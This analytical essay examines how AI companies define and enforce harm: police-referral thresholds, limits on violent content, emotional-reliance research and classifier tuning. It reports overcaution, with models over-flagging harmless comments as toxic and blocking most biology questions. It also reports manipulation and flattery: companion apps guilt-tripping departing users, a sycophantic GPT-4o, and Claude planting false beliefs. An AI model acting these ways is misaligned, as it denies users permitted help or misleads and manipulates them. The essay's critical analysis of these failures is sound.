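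A rough calculation shows how high a bar ought to be. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack and *q* the chance that a referral would prevent the attack. B is how bad the attack would be, and C is how bad a needless referral is. A referral is worth making when

p × q × B > (1 − p) × C

If an attack is as bad as 1,000 needless referrals and a referral would prevent one attack in four, the company should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1 in 251, or about 0.4%. If an attack is only as bad as 100 needless referrals, the threshold rises to 1 in 26, or about 4%. Few people would call even a 4% chance "credible and imminent", so requiring a clear plan before making a referral is probably too strict under either assumption.

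Someone who prefers a higher bar can dispute the numbers. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause families. The values of *q* and C may also change with the number of referrals. A police force that receives three referrals a year will investigate each one, but one that receives 3,000 may only skim most of them, which would lower *q*.

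The best evidence against the decision is that the employees who wanted to tell the police thought the messages were dangerous in June, before the attack. But the public knows about their warning because an attack followed. One attack would make staff look perceptive if they had urged a referral three times that year, but their warning was much weaker if they had done so 200 times and the other 199 users harmed nobody, as with the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o. Even then, one attacker in 200 is 0.5%, just enough to justify a referral under the first set of values above. OpenAI could count how often its staff urged a referral and were overruled.

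The shooting is harder to interpret as evidence. Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether accounts like this one, banned but not referred, lead to an attack once in 1,000 cases or once in 10,000. If it had 500 such accounts, exactly one attack would be about six times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. If it had 20,000, about 20 attacks would be expected at the higher rate, so a single attack would be strong evidence for the lower one. The eight deaths could therefore be evidence that these accounts are more dangerous than the company thought, or less dangerous, depending on how many such accounts there were, which it hasn't published.

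OpenAI's revision of its criteria is more useful evidence about the old criteria than the attack is. If the company loosened them in autumn 2025, it did so on expert advice and without the attack in mind, which suggests that the old criteria were already hard to defend. This inference depends on O'Leary's dates, which she gave two weeks after the shooting, when the company had a strong reason to show that it had already been improving.

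### A hundred attackers among a billion users

Any threshold has to account for how rare attackers are. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 120 of whom are planning an attack. Suppose also that a test identifies 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. A real test would probably be much less accurate.

Attackers flagged: 0.9 × 120 = 108

Other users flagged: 0.0001 × 1,199,999,880 ≈ 120,000

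The company would flag about 1,100 harmless people for every attacker. If it sent every name to the police, they would have about 120,000 people to visit.

This is why OpenAI has people review the flags. If reviewers correctly refer 80% of the attackers that the test catches, how useful the referrals are depends almost entirely on how many harmless users the reviewers dismiss.

| | Attackers | Harmless users | Share who are attackers |
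|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 108 | 120,000 | 0.09% |
| Referred, if reviewers dismiss 99% of harmless users | 86 | 1,200 | 7% |
| Referred, if reviewers dismiss 99.9% | 86 | 120 | 42% |

Now suppose the company starts with the reviewers in the last row and loosens its criteria. They refer 90% of the flagged attackers instead of 80%, but they dismiss only 99% of the harmless users. The company refers about 11 more attackers and 1,080 more harmless users, so about 1% of the *extra* referrals concern an attacker. The change is worth making if the right bar is 0.4%, but not if it is 4%. The average for all referrals, about 7%, is above both bars, so a company judging a new bar has to look separately at the cases that are referred only under the new bar.

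### What OpenAI did next

In April 2026 OpenAI published its law enforcement referral policy, under which staff assess the most serious cases against structured criteria. In October it announced it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also didn't break the total down by country or type of threat, or disclose how many referrals led to an arrest. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new criteria produced more referrals than the old ones would have, or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

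OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports of two cases. In one, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son and himself. BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* quotes a message in which he claimed to have offered someone 50,000 to kill them both and been refused because his son was a child. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil, and police arrested him on 19 June.

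Yeniçağ's *Oğlunun canına kıyacaktı*, which draws on the BBC's reporting, reports that officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which they thought might point to a plan for suicide. The father denies that he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer describes the messages as meaningless talk with a chatbot. Because the investigation was taking too long, a court released him after 54 days with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. At that point nobody had charged him, and the police were still waiting for forensic results and examining his phone for signs that he really had approached a hired killer.

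The OECD's incident monitor has already classified the case, and its AI-generated summary, *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), credits the arrest with preventing potential harm. That may be right, but a prevented attack and a false alarm can leave the same record. A researcher who counted such entries would count this one as a success before the police knew what was in the bottles.

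The police received the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Maíra Fernandes, a Brazilian criminal lawyer, told the BBC that the full conversation could help show whether the chatbot only responded to him or steered him. The replies would also matter to OpenAI's critics, because a company whose chatbot had encouraged a man's plans would be reporting him for a danger that its own product had increased.

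In a clearer case from Florida, a man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. His plan included places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. But because he had given a target and a deadline, OpenAI might well have reported him under the old criteria too. His case is evidence that referrals can work, but it offers little evidence about whether loosening the criteria was wise.

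### New limits on talk about violence

On 30 October OpenAI also changed what ChatGPT will discuss. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the rules that apply to everyone. ChatGPT will be less specific about earlier massacres and their perpetrators, even on points a web search would turn up. It won't reconstruct an attack, including the weapons and how the attacker got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. People can still ask about the effects on victims and how to recognise warning signs. If someone seems to be fixating on violence, ChatGPT can end the chat, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

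TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* explains that signs of violence in recent conversations can also make ChatGPT more cautious about questions that look innocent. ChatGPT no longer gives teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no violent intent.

These rules go further than the change to the referral criteria because they widen the set of answers that OpenAI treats as harmful. A historian who wants to compare two massacres will now get less help, which OpenAI knowingly accepts. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* quotes OpenAI's concern that detailed comparisons of the harm done could "amplify an attacker's notoriety". A chatbot might do that even with widely available facts, so the usual justification for answering, that anyone could find the facts with a search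 engine, doesn't fully address the concern.

The effect the rules would have had in Tumbler Ridge is uncertain. Van Rootselaar turned 18 in August 2025, so the limits for teenagers would have stopped covering her six months before the attack. The limits for all users might have blocked some of the reported answers, but OpenAI already trained its models to refuse help with violence, and another rule helps only if the model follows it. A good rule also doesn't guarantee a timely response. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* mentions a Common Sense Media report that found ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

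### The people wrongly flagged

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned in March that a stricter reporting system would wrongly flag more people. He gave CityNews the examples of parents who came under suspicion for photographing a child in the bath, and of innocent travellers who struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. A successful appeal can restore a ChatGPT account, but it can't undo a police visit or 54 days in custody.

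The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Chinmayi Sharma, a professor at Fordham University, told TechCentral.ie that monitoring tools could flag minority groups more often because of biases in their training data. People who know a company may report them may also stop telling chatbots about their darkest thoughts, including some who might have got useful help. A count of false alarms will not include this harm, because no conversation takes place.

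Therapists face a similar dilemma, and in many places the law requires them to warn people whom a patient credibly threatens. Sharma points out that, unlike AI companies, therapists are professionally trained to assess threats and answer to strict legal standards. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, doubts that current US law extends the duty to warn to chatbots, because that duty rests on a special relationship between therapist and patient. So for now OpenAI mostly sets its own standard, though the lawsuits may change that.

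### What would show that the new bar is better

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months, but hasn't committed to particular figures. It does publish exact counts for other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. Quarterly counts of police referrals since early 2025, alongside the number of accounts that reviewers examined, would at least show how much the new criteria changed referrals.

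A better test would be for OpenAI to draw a random sample of the accounts it banned for violence in the first half of 2025 and give them to reviewers who don't know what happened to the users. Half the reviewers would apply the old referral criteria and half the new. The Tumbler Ridge account should stay out of the sample, because everyone would recognise it. If referrals rose from 10 per 1,000 banned accounts to 15, the new criteria would produce five more police reports per 1,000 bans. If they rose to 300, the new criteria would produce 290 more. People could then argue about whether the increase was too large, knowing roughly how large it was.

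OpenAI would then need to learn what happened after the extra referrals. Police forces could record, after a fixed time such as a year, whether they had found a weapon, evidence of preparation, a person who needed medical help, or no reason for concern. They should agree on these categories before anyone looks at the cases, or hindsight will affect the answers. To find missed cases, someone could check after every mass attack whether the attacker had used ChatGPT, whether OpenAI had flagged the account, and whether it had met the bar for referral. Journalists did this for Tumbler Ridge, but nobody seems to do it routinely.

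Even with all these records, it would take years to count enough attacks to compare the two bars directly. Suppose 20 attackers a year turn out to have used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had referred 8 of them in the year before the change and 12 in the year after. If the bar made no difference and each attacker had an even chance of being referred, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about a quarter of the time.

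## Whether consequences can show that a definition of harm is wrong

Everyone agrees that a school shooting is a harm, so the Tumbler Ridge case could test OpenAI's threshold for calling the police but hardly its definition of harm. A definition is easier to doubt when people disagree about whether anything bad has happened, as they might with *emotional reliance*, which OpenAI added to the standard safety tests for its new models in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the worrying cases as ones where a user shows signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. A man who talks to ChatGPT every evening might fit that description, or he might just enjoy the conversations.

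There is a simple argument that evidence could show whether OpenAI was right to add this category. People use a harm concept to pick out what makes lives go worse. Observation can show whether the cases it covers do that, and whether cases it leaves out do too. A concept that covers the wrong cases does not serve that purpose, so observation can show that a harm concept is wrong.

The premise about failing at a job is hard to deny. The premise about what the concept is for is only partly true of companies, which also ban things to stay within the law or protect their reputations. Evidence that nobody was worse off wouldn't count against a rule made for those reasons. Most of the dispute is about what observation can show.

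Consequences do seem to have shown at least once that a definition of harm was wrong. Psychiatrists used to classify homosexuality as a mental disorder. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported that she had given personality tests to 30 gay men and 30 straight men, and that experts could not reliably tell from the results which men were gay. The American Psychiatric Association dropped the classification in 1973, largely because of protest and the lack of evidence that gay people were ill.

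### Values as predictions

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people should test all their values in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he took a value judgement to be a prediction that if people act in a certain way, they will value the results. One example is a woman who loves ice cream but keeps getting stomach aches. Once she works out that she can't digest lactose, she stops thinking that ordinary ice cream is good for her. She considers giving it up, taking pills or buying a lactose-free brand. She chooses the lactose-free brand and finds out whether she chose well by eating it.

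On this view, OpenAI's category is also a hypothesis. It implies that if ChatGPT nudges users who are very attached to it towards other people, those users and the people around them will later be glad. That could be false, since some users might lose the only company they had and say a year later that they had been better off before. Much of the test's appeal is that people can run it without first agreeing on what a good life is.

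Dewey also noted that people don't learn the consequences of what they never try, a more general form of the selective labels problem.

### What observation can miss

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Suppose a study finds that chatbots cause heavy users to see their friends on two fewer evenings a month. Those users are worse off only if the lost evenings were worth more than whatever replaced them, and counting evenings can't establish that.

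Dewey replied that facts can change what people want as well as how they get it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow, her balance is bad, and a bear on the far side looks hungry. Once she learns this, she no longer wants to reach the lake. But she changes her mind because she doesn't want to get hurt, and Dewey conceded that deliberation always stops at something people hold dear and don't question at the time.

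Hume is therefore right that facts can't show a definition is wrong without a value. Often the value is uncontroversial, because hardly anyone thinks it is good to be injured or to lose every friend. The value was more controversial among psychiatrists in 1973. Hooker's results counted against classifying homosexuality as a disorder only for people who thought that a disorder must involve distress or difficulty in coping. Someone who thought homosexuality was wrong in itself could accept all her results and still classify it as a disorder.

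Observers also have to decide what to record. A company that records only injuries won't notice that users have become lonelier or ruder to their spouses. Because the company chooses its measures using the concept of harm it already has, it may find only the harms it already recognizes. But the results can still contradict expectations. For example, researchers who expect companion chatbots to make people lonelier may measure loneliness and find that it falls. Companies can also ask users open questions, such as what has changed in their lives since they started using the product, and let outsiders choose some of the measures.

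Some harms have no effect on the rest of a person's life. Suppose an employee of a chatbot company secretly reads a woman's conversations for years and never tells anyone. Her health, income and friendships are the same as they would have been otherwise, so a survey comparing her with other users would not detect the harm. Thomas Nagel made a similar point about a man whose friends ridicule him behind his back and are polite to his face. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal hurts because the betrayal was already bad.

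An investigator might find the spying in the company's access logs, but someone would still have to judge that it was bad for her even though it changed nothing else in her life. Dewey could answer that attitudes deserve condemnation for what they usually lead to. On his account, people are right to despise someone who laughs at the victims of a disaster, even if the laughter hurts nobody, because taking pleasure in suffering tends to lead to cruelty. Employees who read strangers' secrets may well tend to misuse them. Yet most people would object to this employee even if they were certain he would never misuse what he read, so the usual consequences don't seem to be the whole reason.

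People can also wrong someone without making her worse off. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to help him imitate his mother's signature, fills in her postal ballot without asking, and votes as she would have. He has wronged her, though she got the vote she wanted. Feinberg would count this as a harm only if it set back one of her interests. A company can accept Feinberg's definition and still forbid the forgery under a rule about honesty or consent. But then it shouldn't defend the rule by predicting bad results, because evidence against that prediction wouldn't affect its actual reason for the rule.

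Even people who agree on all the consequences may weigh them differently. Suppose a companion chatbot comforts 30 of every 100 lonely users and leads 3 to stop seeing their friends. Some people would call the chatbot harmful and others would think the comfort outweighs the harm, and a larger trial that confirmed these rates wouldn't settle the disagreement. Evidence about how long the effects last could bring the two sides closer, for example by showing that the 3 users were seeing their friends again within a month or that the comfort wore off after a week. If people still disagreed after seeing such evidence, they would be disagreeing about values.

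### Letting cases and principles correct each other

Philosophers usually handle such disagreements with *reflective equilibrium*, a method that John Rawls described in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that it starts from *considered judgements*, the verdicts people reach when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. They then look for principles that explain these verdicts. When a principle and a verdict clash, they revise one or the other, and continue until their principles and verdicts agree.

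A team revising a rule on emotional reliance might start with a case that looks clearly wrong. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which manipulated users who said goodbye, for instance by making them feel guilty. But the team sees nothing wrong with a widower who tells a chatbot about his day, as he used to tell his wife. It drafts a principle that reliance is harmful when it replaces other people.

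Then someone mentions a novelist who cancels a month of dinners to finish a book with a chatbot's help. Under the principle, this counts as harm. The team could accept that or narrow the principle to users who would regret the trade. But the narrower version would exclude a teenager who has no friends left and doesn't miss them, so the team has to keep revising it.

Evidence about consequences can bear on a definition of harm by changing the judgements about cases used to test it. If research showed that widowers who talk to chatbots every evening lose touch with their children, the team would have reason to reconsider its judgement about the widower. Rawls treated even firm convictions as open to revision, calling them "provisional fixed points". He also distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, which mostly makes the initial judgements more consistent, from wide reflective equilibrium,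 which also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant findings from fields such as psychology.

Critics object that reflective equilibrium may only make a group's shared prejudice more coherent. Psychiatrists in 1950 could have brought their principles into perfect agreement with their judgements about cases without ever doubting that gay people were ill. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* replies that background theories and other people's beliefs can remove bias from judgements. Hooker's tests and the later protests did something like this for psychiatry. But this works only if the group considers such findings and listens to such people. A company team that consults only its own colleagues could deliberate for months and still only make its existing views more consistent.

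Rawls let people discard judgements they weren't confident about, a safeguard that can make this problem worse. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels only a faint attraction to equality. Discarding that faint judgement would remove the one thing that might have changed his mind. OpenAI's testers felt only that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off, so filtering by confidence would have discarded their doubts too.

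Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium, argued that a background theory needs support independent of the judgements it is supposed to justify. A company that defended its definition of toxicity by citing how much toxicity its classifier finds would fail this test, because the company trained the classifier on that definition.

### Finding an error or deciding a new case

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, and thinking harder about the word "vehicle" won't settle it. Hart called this the *open texture* of rules. A judge who bans bicycles is making a choice that the rule left open, rather than discovering what it meant all along.

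The wording of one of OpenAI's tests, "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT", has the same open texture. It clearly covers someone who has dropped every friend to talk to the model and clearly doesn't cover someone who only wishes the model good night. It might cover a student who can't start an essay without the model's encouragement. If OpenAI decides next year that the student counts, it won't have found a mistake in its concept, and earlier models that encouraged him weren't breaking the rule. OpenAI should announce the change as a decision and give reasons.

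Now suppose many of the users who just say good night turned out to be withdrawing from their families because of it. That would be evidence of an error in the rule, since cases it clearly excluded would be causing the damage it was supposed to prevent.

Consequences can still help with unclear cases. If the park rule exists to keep walkers safe, the number of walkers hit by bicycles is relevant to whether to ban bicycles. Knowing that number can help the judge choose better, but it doesn't show that anyone had been wrong before.

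Harm concepts also tend to widen. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described *concept creep* in psychology, where terms such as abuse, bullying, trauma and addiction had come to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. Bullying, for instance, once mostly meant cruelty between schoolchildren, but it came to include cruelty between adults at work. Haslam thought this widening could be good, because it leads people to take neglected suffering seriously, or bad, because it leads them to see ordinary troubles as injuries.

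OpenAI has widened its safety tests from suicide to emotional reliance. A company learns something by widening a concept, rather than just giving old behaviour a new name, if it has evidence that the new cases hurt people in ways it already recognised as harmful, and if that evidence could have shown that they didn't.

People can also widen a concept without learning anything new or deciding to change it. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple ones blue, even when the researchers had warned them that blue dots would become rarer. Similarly, once a new safeguard removes the worst flagged conversations, the staff who review them may start to see merely unpleasant ones as severe. A company could check for this by mixing conversations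 that its reviewers labelled a year earlier in with new ones and seeing whether the labels change.

### Does emotional reliance make people lonelier?

The best-known evidence on emotional reliance comes from a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published in March 2025, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), with an average of 109 people in each of the nine combinations. They measured loneliness, emotional dependence, time with real people and problematic chatbot use before and after the four weeks, according to a commentary by Ophir and colleagues (2025).

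Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at reducing loneliness, but their advantage shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. OpenAI reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially with heavy use. A classifier that checked only personal conversations for reliance might therefore miss many people who were becoming dependent.

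People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were also lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers hadn't assigned the hours at random, though, so longer use may not have been the cause. Suppose some participants fell out with a friend during the trial, felt lonely and filled their evenings with the chatbot. Heavy use and loneliness would then go together even if the chatbot did nothing or helped a little. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that these links aren't causal. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

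*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) added a group without AI. People either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games every day for 21 days. Among the 183 participants, the study found no overall effect of Replika on loneliness or relationships with other people. If about half were in each group, a simple comparison could easily miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so Replika may still have had a modest effect in either direction. A follow-up four weeks later, also reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, found that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

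Loneliness can change during a study for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, but loneliness also fell in the control group. On most days the chatbot users were still less lonely than the controls, so the sessions probably gave some relief, though less than a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

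The choice of measure can also change the result. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their chatbot use later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use had no significant effect, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. A company using only one of these measures could honestly have reported either that chatbots make people lonelier or that lonely people turn to chatbots.

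Healthy company and unhealthy dependence may also have different effects. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed people in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, but among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. This fits OpenAI's distinction, but the survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show which came first.

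None of these studies could refute OpenAI's category, because it defines attachment as a concern only when it comes at the expense of something that matters. A user who loses nothing falls outside it. Research can instead test whether the supposed signs of reliance predict such a loss. For example, OpenAI shows ChatGPT gently correcting a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. A study could follow people who say such things and check whether they are losing friends. So far, the evidence gives little reason to treat long or intimate conversations as harmful in themselves.

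Weak evidence may still justify a mild response. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT says that it is glad the user enjoys talking with it, but that it wants to add to what other people give the user, not replace it. A user who didn't need to hear this has lost a few seconds and may feel patronised. Closing the user's account would require much better evidence.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possibly heightened attachment, and that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies in this area by about 80%. But it judged the replies by its own guidelines, so the 80% figure doesn't show whether anyone sees more of their friends. To test the prediction in Dewey's way, OpenAI could recruit consenting users who show these signs, give the advice to a random half, and ask both halves six months later how their lives are going.

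### When models and people disagree about toxicity

Researchers can sometimes tell without studying outcomes that a system is misjudging harm. In October 2026, Yue and Vance's *"You" Is Not Toxic* compared what people and language models call toxic in 1.25 million comments on news articles. Crowd workers, usually four per comment, had rated each comment without seeing the one it replied to. Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold.

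Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question with the same definitions and flagged 22%. The table shows results for a sample of about 60,000 comments, with agreement measured by Cohen's kappa. For comments that the crowd considered harmless, the last column gives the model's flag rate on those with at least four words like "you" or "your", divided by its flag rate on those with none.

| Model | Share flagged | Agreement with the crowd | Effect of "you" |
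|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, own judgement | 22.3% | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| Haiku, flagging about as many as the crowd | 7.5% | 0.31 | 5.1 |
| Sonnet, own judgement | 27.1% | 0.23 | 3.1 |
| Sonnet, flagging about as many as the crowd | 7.5% | 0.33 | 4.3 |
| Five open models, flagging about as many as the crowd | 7.4–7.5% | 0.21–0.30 | 3.3–5.0 |

Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among the comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those with no words like "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. Changing "you" to "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a thread lowered the share Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%, and changing "they" to "you" in similar replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%.

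The models are unlikely to be noticing rudeness that people miss. Yue and Vance looked at comments where no rater had voted for toxicity or for a related problem such as an insult, and the share that Haiku flagged still rose from 8.3% to 42.9% as the number of words like "you" increased. If those flags were right, four raters at a time would have overlooked something toxic in nearly half of the comments with the most "you"s. The models had the raters' definitions, so the fault is mainly in how they applied the concept.

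The researchers found the fault by relying on a judgement that almost everyone shares, that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself. This is close to how Rawls thought cases and principles correct each other. But when the researchers gave Haiku this judgement as an instruction, it distorted the pattern of toxicity in the threads even more.

That pattern matters because people say "you" more often deeper in a thread. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 according to the crowd's. A website that relied on Haiku's labels might conclude that long exchanges cause abuse and limit them. Yue and Vance prove that even a labeller that agrees closely with the crowd (a kappa of 0.9) and flags as many comments could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The problem may be smaller in chatbot logs.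 In one set of human-chatbot dialogues, the presence of "you" did not raise Haiku's false positives, though turns with three or more such words drew more flags than turns with none.

The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. For 9,903 of the replies, other researchers had collected new ratings from people who could see the comment being answered. These raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. Misreading alone doesn't explain the difference, so a company that uses either set of labels has to decide how much context should count, which it can't settle from the agreement figures.

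The raters' definition also contains a prediction, that a comment is likely to make "you" leave a discussion. The raters weren't the people addressed, who might react more strongly to hostility aimed at them than a stranger would. Someone could test the prediction by checking whether people leave more often after receiving such comments. Yue and Vance compared labels with other labels, so their results can't show which comments drive people away.

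### Who decides when the facts run out

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with sensitive conversations by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or giving advice. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How far this exceeds chance depends on how often they approved replies. If each approved half, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement, the middle of the reported range, would give a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.48. If each approved 80%, chance agreement would rise to 68% and kappa would fall to about 0.19.

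Clinicians are well placed to judge whether a reply could worsen someone's psychosis, but they have no special authority on how much solitude a healthy adult should choose. Some of their disagreements may be about questions of the second kind. Polling more clinicians would show how common each view is, but not which view is right.

Users know more about what they want from their own lives. But in the study by Sharma and colleagues, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs from Claude still rated the conversations highly, so users can't be the only judges. They also can't speak for people outside the conversation. For example, a man who wants to find his former partner may be happy with an answer that puts her in danger.

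Companies have the data and can act within days, and somebody has to decide unclear cases as they arrive. But their staff don't meet Rawls's condition of having nothing to gain. A company may earn more from users who stay attached, which is a reason to define reliance narrowly, and it may face lawsuits if a user is harmed, which is a reason to define it broadly. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out.

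Legislators and courts can bind unwilling companies and protect people who never agreed to a company's terms. But laws change slowly, and legislators trying to define unhealthy attachment to a chatbot today would have to rely on the same inconclusive trials as everyone else.

Who should decide therefore depends on what is in dispute. Independent researchers with access to company data should settle whether heavy use isolates people. When adults mainly risk their own time and friendships, they should have most of the say, perhaps through a setting that turns off reminders to see other people. When someone else is in danger, as with the woman in hiding, the law should set a minimum level of protection that neither the user nor the company can waive.

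Companies will still have to decide many cases that fall in between, and they could explain their decisions as Hart's judges do. Courts publish their reasons when they decide what an unclear rule covers, so people can dispute those reasons and compare new cases with earlier ones. OpenAI could publish its reasons in the case of the student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT's encouragement, with his identifying details removed, and include the arguments of the clinicians who disagreed.

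## Changing classifiers and model behaviour in response

Once a company has decided what a rule should cover, its engineers have to get a classifier or a model to follow it. They can move a threshold, rewrite the rules, retrain on new examples or change what happens after something is flagged. These changes may look the same to users, but they correct different mistakes.

### Four repairs to one classifier

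Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot receives 10,000 questions about medicines, including 100 about lethal doses, which its rules restrict. A classifier catches 95 of those 100 and wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900. The table shows what each repair might do.

| Repair | Restricted requests caught | Allowed requests flagged | What a flagged user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | A refusal |
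| Raise the threshold | 85 of 100 | 400 of 9,900 | A refusal |
| Rewrite the rule, but don't retrain | 67 of 70 | 1,018 of 9,930 | A refusal |
| Retrain under the old rule | 95 of 100 | 400 of 9,900 | A refusal |
| Change the response | 95 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | A weaker model's answer |

Raising the threshold spares 590 harmless users but lets ten more restricted requests through. It doesn't change the order of the scores. If a nurse's question about treating an overdose scores 0.9 and a poisoner's vaguer question scores 0.7, any threshold that stops the poisoner also stops the nurse. Retraining can correct the order, so in this example it spares the same 590 users without letting any more restricted requests through. OpenAI also changed a threshold for its human reviewers when it revised its criteria for police referrals.

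In the third row, staff decide to allow vets' questions about putting animals down, which make up 30 of the 100 restricted requests. Until somebody retrains the classifier, it still flags the same 1,085 requests, but 28 of those flags change from correct to false positives. The error figures therefore get slightly worse even though the rule has improved.

Changing the response doesn't affect either count, but it can reduce the harm each false positive does. Anthropic made this kind of change when it replaced its hidden safeguard on AI development with a visible fallback, a reversal Goldman reported in June 2026.

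### Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry because it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real science. It didn't cite an injury caused by a user as a reason. In one test, models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, though Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. Gene therapies use this virus as a carrier, but someone might use the same skill to design a dangerous virus.

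Anthropic accepted a crude block because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Estimates of how much it blocked varied with the questions asked. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw about 8% of its tasks fall back to a weaker model, while another tester, Vals AI, met refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible because Anthropic's is an average over all sessions, most of which come from people who never ask about biology.

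Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier constitution to describe benign uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then developed new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. It still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus 5. Because the rules and the training data changed together, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the reduction.

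The company published much less about harmful requests. It said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate for either version and didn't say how many harmful requests it had tried. The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more of these requests, because it counts correct and mistaken fallbacks together. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, five of which stopped somebody who wanted a weapon. The new one would produce 150, which might include all five or only two of them.

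Misses also matter more as models improve. In September, Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

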